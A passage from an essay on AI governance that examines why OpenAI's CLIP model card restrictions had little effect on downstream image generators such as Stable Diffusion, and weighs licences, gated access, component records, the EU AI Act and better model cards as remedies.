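OpenAI's conduct makes the charge more serious. In April 2022, fifteen months after the date on CLIP's card, OpenAI began previewing DALL·E 2, which generates images from CLIP's vectors. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) quotes Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, as saying that some researchers were eager to release it because "others were catching up". In its risk document for DALL·E 2, OpenAI acknowledged that the demonstration could lead others to invest more in such technology. By then, anyone could download the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion would use. An impressive product built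 on CLIP probably influenced developers more than a paragraph advising them not to deploy CLIP.

In OpenAI's defence, a company can consistently do something itself while advising people without its resources against it. The card was addressed to people who received the weights. Unlike them, OpenAI could retrain CLIP on its private data. Because OpenAI ran DALL·E 2 on its own servers, it could also refuse prompts, change the filters or withdraw access after release.

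That defence works only if OpenAI used those means, because the card requires prior study and makes no exception for its author. It also doesn't explain the unrestricted licence. OpenAI could have kept the weights private, as it did with the first DALL·E, but then outsiders could not have examined CLIP's biases for themselves, and such examination was one of the uses the card was meant to encourage.

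### Testing before release

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, a practice known as red teaming. According to Vox, one of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed. At first about 400 people had access, including employees, board members and selected academics and artists. None of them could use the model commercially.

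OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that these users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI improved its text filters and began admitting up to 1,000 more people a week. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* describes this as phased deployment, which led to a wider beta release in July. The company also took steps to prevent photorealistic pictures of real people's faces.

This comes close to what the card required. The testers used the whole system, including its filters, for the task it would perform as a product. This gives better evidence about a generator than testing CLIP alone, because it includes whatever the other parts add or correct.

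The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that OpenAI was more concerned with preventing violent and sexual images than with bias. OpenAI knew about the stereotypes, and its risk document included skewed results for "lawyer" and "flight attendant". It went ahead with the preview anyway and corrected for race and gender three months later. None of this breaches the card, which requires study but sets no standard for products to meet.

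The card puts study before deployment, an order that is also hard to follow strictly. Brundage told Vox that developers cannot predict many of the problems that appear once people use a system. If he is right, part of the study requires a small deployment. A year earlier, commercial customers were using the text generator GPT-3 while scholars were still testing it for bias. Vox asked Sandhini Agarwal, lead author on OpenAI's study of CLIP's biases, about this, and she replied that "maybe that should change for future models". The non-commercial preview of DALL·E 2 was a change of that kind.

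Stable Diffusion also had testers before its release. In its launch announcement, Stability AI said that more than 10,000 people were making 1.7 million images a day with it. The company gave researchers the weights on 10 August 2022 and released them to everyone on 22 August. The trial produced far more images than the early preview of DALL·E 2. But we can't tell from the number of images what the testers looked for, or whether they compared how the generator depicted different groups.

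Even a careful trial could not have fully satisfied CLIP's card, because a developer who publishes weights doesn't know all the settings in which people will use them. A drawing app for children needs different tests from a tool for advertising agencies. Stable Diffusion's developers could test its default behaviour, but each service would have to test its own version with its own filters and users. OpenAI had been in much the same position as Stable Diffusion's developers when it released CLIP.

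### The card as information

A more favourable view is that the card was meant to inform, and it did. OpenAI told readers about CLIP's biases and the need for testing, and it was up to them whether to act. Brundage took a similar view of bias in general. He told Vox that, since nobody had a reliable solution, much of the work consisted of "being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations".

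On this view, the release of DALL·E 2 is consistent with the card. The word "currently" allowed for later deployment, and OpenAI tested the finished system before offering it widely. It took a similar approach with DALL·E 3, and says it prepared for deployment with red teaming by outside experts and evaluations of the main risks.

A developer who read the card in 2022 and wanted to comply would have struggled to know when to stop testing. Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Vox that the field had no agreed way to measure bias. The same article quotes researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, who wrote that without standards developers might have to set their own rules for deployment. A company that wanted to deploy therefore had to judge for itself whether it had met OpenAI's condition.

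Information also has to reach the people who need it, and the generators' cards left out CLIP's limits. People who use an app built on Stable Diffusion can't consider a warning about CLIP if they have never heard of it.

A card can even discourage further thought. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) suggest that developers may like model cards because, once they have declared a model's limits, "the matter is settled". One engineer they interviewed said that a contractor had written his team's first model card, and others did not think customers wanted such documents. CLIP's card was better grounded, since it drew on a substantial study by OpenAI's researchers, but it still resembles a declaration made once and then left alone. OpenAI did not add later audits' findings about image generators, and the card has no procedure for developers who reused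 CLIP to add what they had learned.

### Somebody else's job

Widder and Nafus think the problem is how developers divide up the work. They interviewed 27 AI engineers from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm but nearly always thought that someone else should deal with it.

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from parts that others can use without understanding their inner workings. CLIP's text encoder is such a part. An image generator's developers need to know what text it accepts and what vectors it returns, but not which websites its training captions came from. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also makes it easier for developers to treat a component's social effects as details they can ignore.

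The engineers gave different accounts depending on where they worked in the chain. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels. Another had built a translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used and thought "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers kept him away from certain social questions.

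Stable Diffusion's developers seem to have made a similar distinction, since their warnings covered the generator's pictures but not the encoder inside it. But the interviews do not prove that the developers thought like Widder and Nafus's participants, a small group recruited partly through existing contacts.

Cobbe and colleagues describe a further obstacle, the "accountability horizon", beyond which a participant cannot see the rest of the supply chain. It is often only one or two steps away. The producer of a component doesn't know how people will use it, and those who use it don't know how the producer made it. Cobbe and colleagues consider tools such as model cards "of limited help" here, because a card describes one component and the missing information is about how components interact. Guarantees that hold for each part separately may fail when someone combines the parts, as OpenAI's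 test of GLIDE with the public CLIP weights had shown.

Their analysis mainly concerns AI that companies run as an online service, whereas CLIP's weights could be downloaded. OpenAI had less control than a service provider because it could not see how people used CLIP or cut off their access. Stable Diffusion's developers had the encoder on their own machines and could run whatever tests they liked. They could therefore learn more about it than a service's customers usually can, which makes ignorance a weaker excuse for them.

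*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why companies that use AI may be unaware of risks created earlier in the supply chain. Suppliers may withhold what they know, they may not know about the risk, or the risk may arise only when several components interact. The first reason does not explain the case of CLIP, because OpenAI had published its findings on bias. The other two fit better, because OpenAI had not tested CLIP's text encoder for image generation, and the encoder's effect on pictures depends on the denoiser trained to use it.

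Blaming the division of labour can excuse everyone. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain. But Widder and Nafus also found engineers working on modular software who considered how others might use their work and acted on their concerns. One team removed parts of its tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. Another gave low priority to a client's plan to track garment workers' movements until the client withdrew.

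*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators assign responsibility based on each participant's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Under that rule, a public image service would bear much of the responsibility for its pictures, because it can filter them and knows its customers. Stable Diffusion's developers would share that responsibility because they chose the encoder and the training data. OpenAI would be responsible mainly for what it knew or could easily have found out about CLIP, perhaps including the association with the word "terrorist" that Hamidieh and colleagues later reported.

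Widder and Nafus offer several remedies. Companies could define more clearly who completes each part of a model card, and let later developers add to it. They could also support cards with contracts and ask their suppliers more questions. The most radical proposal is to build systems with and for particular groups instead of releasing components for general reuse. For CLIP, that would have meant giving up the generality that made it useful to so many developers.

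### When a card can change a decision

A model card is most likely to change what a developer does if it reaches them while they can still choose another component, its reasons apply to the planned use, and ignoring it has consequences.

The developers who selected Stable Diffusion's text encoder could have chosen another. They knew the CLIP paper, since their own model card links to it, but we don't know whether they read CLIP's model card. After the release, most people got the encoder with the generator and could not easily replace it, so a warning that reached them then came too late to be of much use.

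OpenAI's general reason for the restriction, that each task needs testing, applied to image generators, but the evidence it gave was about labeling photographs. A developer could honestly have thought that this evidence had little to do with encoding prompts. Even a plainly relevant warning was not always enough. Frigate's developers initially used OpenAI's CLIP to search security footage, although the card permanently excluded surveillance.

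Developers faced few consequences for ignoring the card. The licence imposed no penalty for doing so, and a frozen text encoder attracts less attention than the pictures people see. Reputation can matter to companies, and one engineer told Widder and Nafus that his had cancelled a contract with a customer whose unethical use of its software had been widely reported. But critics of a biased picture will usually blame the generator's developer without asking which encoder it used or what that encoder's card advised.

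Following the card would have taken more work. Stable Diffusion's developers would have had to either test the generator in each setting where people might use it, which they could not do, or replace CLIP. Replacing it was possible, since Rombach and colleagues had previously trained their own text encoder. But a new encoder trained on LAION's captions would probably have learned many of the same stereotypes, and the developers would have had to test it too.

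OpenAI was in a different position with DALL·E 2 because it had written the warning and also chose the component, controlled the service and had its name on the product. It tested the system, but it had strong reasons to do so even without CLIP's card, so those tests are poor evidence that the card influenced anyone.

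## What could give such a statement force?

OpenAI could have made some of CLIP's limits legally binding by writing them into the licence. Two months before CLIP appeared, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued for "legally enforceable" limits on use and showed how to turn the contents of an AI FactSheet, a document similar to a model card, into licence terms. The main alternatives are restricted access, records of components, legislation and better cards. They differ in who has to act and in how many of the steps from CLIP to Stable Diffusion they cover.

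### The licence on Stable Diffusion

Licences of this kind became known as RAILs, for "responsible AI licences". They permit reuse, forbid listed uses and oblige anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* describes a naming scheme in which an "Open" RAIL also allows free use and redistribution for any purpose not on the list. Stable Diffusion's first public weights came with such a licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), adapted from the licence for the language model BLOOM.

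An attachment lists eleven kinds of forbidden use, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing people, giving medical advice and producing information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. Two of the eleven cover discrimination, including uses that have an unintended discriminatory effect.

Clause 4 requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to write the restrictions into their own agreement with the recipient and hand over a copy of the licence. "Distribution" includes running the model as an online service, so the duty also applies to the operator of an app whose customers never receive the weights. CLIP's MIT licence imposed no such duty.

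The restrictions do not mention CLIP, surveillance or facial recognition, and it is doubtful whether they cover the CLIP encoder on its own. The licence defines the model as weights trained wholly or partly on the generator's data, which fits the complete download, but OpenAI had trained the encoder on different data. This matters little in practice, because anyone can get the encoder from OpenAI without restrictions. A downstream developer can add terms to a package but cannot withdraw permission that the original developer has already given to everyone.

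### What a RAIL licence on CLIP would have changed

If OpenAI had turned the whole card into licence terms, including the ban on deployed use, Stable Diffusion's developers could not have let others use a package containing CLIP commercially. They would probably have trained their own text encoder, as Rombach and colleagues had done before, or used T5, which Google had already released. Stable Diffusion's training pictures would still have been just as skewed. The terms would not have affected DALL·E 2, since OpenAI needs no licence for its own model.

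If CLIP's licence had banned only surveillance, the ban would have applied to Stable Diffusion and every app built on it without hindering any of them. It would have mattered more for the person-tracking model that Li and colleagues made from CLIP's image encoder, because that model is a derivative of CLIP in the ordinary sense.

OpenCLIP is a harder case because LAION trained it from scratch, but on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected. Stable Diffusion's licence counts a new model as a derivative if it was made by transferring patterns from the old model's output to make the new one perform similarly. If CLIP's licence had included the same wording, a lawyer could argue that CLIP's similarity scores are output and that LAION transferred their pattern by filtering with them. Opposing counsel could reply that OpenCLIP was trained on web captions, not on the scores. If a court accepted the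 reply, LAION could have provided a replacement free of OpenAI's terms within about twenty months of CLIP's release.

### Many licences, few surviving terms

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted RAIL licences among the licensed models on Hugging Face, first in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) and again in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). The number in the last row was calculated from their percentage and their total of almost 650,000 licensed models.

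| Date | Models with a RAIL licence | Share of licensed models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1 |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10 |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1 |

The growth began just after Stable Diffusion's release, and in January 2024 text-to-image models were the most common type to use such licences. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as still growing in 2025. The number had grown, but the share had halved, even though the later count also seems to include licences with use restrictions that are not called RAIL. The size of the fall is uncertain because *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) used different categories and put specialised machine-learning licences at 19 per cent in April 2025.

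A restriction on a model helps only if it reaches the people who use the model in software. Jewitt and colleagues linked 6,999 models to the GitHub projects whose code runs them and compared the licences. Of the projects that used a model with a machine-learning licence, only 0.4 per cent carried a licence of that type. In *Don't Trust the Label*, a later audit of a different sample by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), the figure was 4.2 per cent. StarCoder, a model that writes program code, has a licence that restricts its use, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped those restrictions.

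Not all of these cases are breaches. Both audits compare licence labels, and an application's MIT label may be meant only for its own code. Many applications also contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when run. Still, the figures show that someone who reads only the application's licence will almost never learn what the model's licence forbids.

Enforcement is the other weak point. McDuff and colleagues (2025) write that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". A code scanner can find a restricted model in a program, but it cannot tell whether someone uses the program to harass people. McDuff and colleagues also note that nobody has tested such clauses in court. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence family, points out that lawyers are expensive and that a successful plaintiff may win little more than a promise to stop. It adds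 that imperfect terms can still be worth having. They probably work best on companies with lawyers and a reputation to lose, such as a camera manufacturer, and worst on anonymous individuals. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that RAIL licences express useful commitments but need other oversight as well.

Some developers object to such terms on principle, because open-source software lets anyone run it for any purpose and a list of forbidden purposes contradicts that. The objection matters in practice because many companies and projects accept only standard open-source licences. According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back again. Microsoft releases its Phi language models under open-source licences and gives its advice on risky uses separately, as OpenAI did with CLIP.

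### Controlling access

Stable Diffusion's licence reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but that right is of little use once the files are on someone else's computer. A developer who wants practical control has to either establish it before sharing the weights or withhold them.

With a gated download, the hosting site releases the files only after the user logs in, shares contact details and accepts the terms. The publisher can approve requests automatically or one by one. A gate on CLIP would have shown Stable Diffusion's developers the card while they were choosing an encoder. It would also have given OpenAI a list of people to contact when researchers found new problems.

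The MIT licence would have undermined the gate, because the first person to get access could have published a copy. Frigate's developers got their CLIP files from a republished copy. Most users of Stable Diffusion would not have encountered the gate, since the encoder came with the generator. To reach them, OpenAI would have needed licence terms requiring every redistributor to set up a similar gate, and it would have had to enforce them.

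The stricter option is to keep the weights and offer an interface, meaning an online service that runs the model and returns results. Microsoft, for example, limits its face recognition service to customers it manages. What outsiders could have built on a CLIP interface depends on what it returned:

- If it returned only similarity scores, people could have ranked pictures and filtered data. CLIP guidance would have been impractical because it needs the gradient, and Stable Diffusion could not have used CLIP to encode prompts.
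- If it returned the text encoder's 77 vectors, Stable Diffusion's developers could have collected them for every training caption. But each new prompt would also have needed a request to OpenAI for as long as anyone used the generator, so OpenAI could have seen the reuse and stopped it.

This control would have hindered research. Nobody outside OpenAI could have edited the text encoder to reduce bias, as *LightFair* did, or checked whether OpenAI had changed the model between two audits. Luccioni and colleagues ran into a similar problem with DALL·E 2. Giving researchers access before the public hinders research less, but the researcher-only period has to be long enough to be useful, and Stable Diffusion's lasted twelve days.

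### Listing the parts

Software companies increasingly keep a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists for affected products. An AI bill of materials extends this to models and datasets.

Stability AI names both CLIP encoders in the prose of its Stable Diffusion XL model card, but not in the header that software reads, which contains only a licence and two tags. Hugging Face lets developers declare a base model in the header and uses these declarations to draw family trees of models. This base-model field suits models that someone has fine-tuned, merged or compressed, but not frozen components.

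SPDX, an open standard for bills of materials, has had an AI profile since 2024, with fields for a model's limitations, intended application and safety risk assessment. If Stable Diffusion's developers had had such a format and filled it in for each component, every copy of the model that kept the file could have included CLIP's exclusions.

There is little public evidence on how many developers produce such records, and the figures for simpler declarations are low. In their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues report that 7.1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have declared training datasets, and that 65 per cent have no recognisable licence tag. They found no existing tool that could automatically follow licences from dataset to model to application. A prototype they built in 2025 detects conflicts between licences and suggests compatible ones. It flagged conflicts in 35.5 per cent of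 the links between models and applications, compared with 3.2 per cent for a European Commission compatibility table that does not cover the newer machine-learning licences.

Even a good licence checker would not have flagged a problem with CLIP, because the MIT licence is compatible with almost everything and OpenAI had stated the limits on CLIP's use in the model card. A useful record for CLIP would therefore have to include statements about use as well as licences.

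Stable Diffusion's developers left CLIP's text encoder unchanged, so its weights in the generator's files match OpenAI's, apart from rounding. A hosting site could identify frozen components like this one by comparing uploads with a library of well-known encoders, and add the missing link itself. The library would not need to cover every model to be useful. Jewitt and colleagues found that a tenth of the datasets without a declared licence accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on such a dataset. Encoder use is probably similarly concentrated, since CLIP and two OpenCLIP models cover most of the Stable Diffusion family.

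### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to inform people who build on someone else's model. The first concerns high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* text requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model or component in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) says this is meant to let providers who depend on such suppliers meet their own obligations.

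Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says that developers of open components "should be encouraged" to provide documentation such as model cards, as OpenAI had already done for CLIP. An ordinary image generator is also not a high-risk system, so Article 25 would rarely apply to Stable Diffusion.

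The article does give legal effect to one kind of statement about intended use. Someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help, for instance by disclosing known failures, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The new provider must then meet those duties without guaranteed help. The rule applies to AI systems, so a card for a bare model like CLIP would not trigger it.

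The second duty falls on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 53* text requires them to give downstream developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. Whether CLIP would count depends on the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a model should normally count if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

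CLIP's training compute is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, where a token is a piece of text or a square of the picture:

$$C\approx 6\,n\,(P_vT_v+P_tT_t)$$

OpenAI went through its 400 million pairs 32 times in training, so n is 12.8 billion. In ViT-L/14, the image encoder has about 304 million parameters ($P_v$) and processes 257 tokens per picture ($T_v$). The text encoder has 123 million parameters ($P_t$) and processes 77 tokens per caption ($T_t$). The result is about 7 × 10²¹ operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. According to OpenAI's paper, training took twelve days on 256 V100 processors. Even at their theoretical top speed, those processors could have performed only a third of the required 10²³ operations in that time.

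CLIP also fails the other half of the criterion, because it produces vectors and scores. Larger OpenCLIP models come closer on compute but don't generate anything either.

The guidelines allow exceptions for a model that misses the criterion but competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. One could argue that CLIP does, since OpenAI tested it on dozens of datasets and others have built it into very different systems. But the Act's recitals associate generality with at least a billion parameters, more than twice as many as ViT-L/14 has, and CLIP performs all its tasks by comparing vectors. It would probably not count as a general-purpose model, although the guidelines are not binding and the final decision rests with the EU's Court of Justice.

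Stable Diffusion 1 generates images from text, but it would also fall below the threshold if its processors ran at a third of top speed, since the 150,000 processor hours listed on its card would then amount to about 6 × 10²² operations. The Commission had first proposed a threshold of 10²², according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Stable Diffusion 1 would have exceeded that threshold, but CLIP would not.

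If CLIP did count as a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act, its open-source release could still exempt OpenAI from informing downstream developers. But OpenAI would have to publish a summary of the training data, which it has kept private. It would also lose the open-source exemption in Article 25.

RAIL licences may not qualify for the exemption because they restrict use. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) quotes the guidelines as saying that a licence without full rights to use, modify and redistribute a model is not open source under the Act, but adds that the Commission may accept proportionate restrictions. A developer who forbids harmful uses could therefore have more documentation duties than one who forbids nothing.

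Amendments to the EU AI Act that postponed the rules for high-risk systems entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission gives older general-purpose models a separate deadline.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
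| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as machinery |

### A card for a component

All these instruments can only pass on what the developer has written, and CLIP's card contained nothing about encoding prompts. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which lists what providers of general-purpose models must tell downstream developers, is a useful starting point for a better card. The list covers the types of system into which others can integrate the model, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the origin of the training data. For CLIP, that would have meant naming image generators and stating the 77-token input limit. But the list does not require bias test results. inno3's *Open Source and AI* announces a related "AI Model Component" note to accompany open-source licences.

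A component card could also include tests for each reuse that the developer can foresee. OpenAI could have run every test in the middle column below with CLIP and existing image collections.

| Reuse | Test by the component's developer | Test by the adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring pictures | Score one mixed set of photographs against many occupations and report averages by gender | Repeat with the generator's own pictures |
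| Filtering data | Report how many pairs pass at several thresholds, by language and group | Count who remains in the filtered dataset |
| Encoding prompts | Rank a balanced set of faces against single words, and check whether captions with swapped colours get distinct vectors | Generate pictures from neutral prompts and count who appears |

OpenAI could have foreseen from the start that CLIP would be used to score generated images, because it announced CLIP on the same day as pictures that CLIP had ranked. Using CLIP to encode prompts for a generator was less obvious in January 2021. By the time OpenAI released the ViT-L/14 weights a year later, CLIP's use in generators was well known, so that release was the natural time to add a section to the card.

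The results of such tests may not apply to every use. OpenAI's test with crime-related labels, for example, would have suggested the wrong pattern for the criminals that image generators depict, so a model card should say which uses a result does not apply to. No developer can anticipate every reuse, and a long list of expected tests could discourage small teams from publishing models. Still, a developer choosing an encoder has a practical reason to read that it confuses the colours of two cubes, and might then read the next line, about gender.

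### Who has to act

| Instrument | Original developer | Adopter | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL licence | Chooses the terms and pays to enforce them | Passes them on | Courts decide whether they hold |
| Gated download | Sets the conditions | Accepts them | Hosting site checks users |
| Interface | Runs the service indefinitely | Depends on it | None needed |
| Record of components | Publishes limits that software can read | Lists the parts | Hosting site can require or detect them |
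| AI Act | Informs downstream developers, unless exempt | Meets the duties for its own system | Regulators enforce |
| Component card | Tests the part | Tests the combination | Auditors can check both |

The first three depend on a decision the original developer makes at release. Once OpenAI had published CLIP under the MIT licence, no one could impose them on the copies already in circulation.

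In August 2022, Stable Diffusion's developers could have linked to CLIP's model card and counted who appeared in pictures generated from neutral prompts. Neither step required OpenAI's help. Hugging Face, which hosted both models' pages, could also have added the link.
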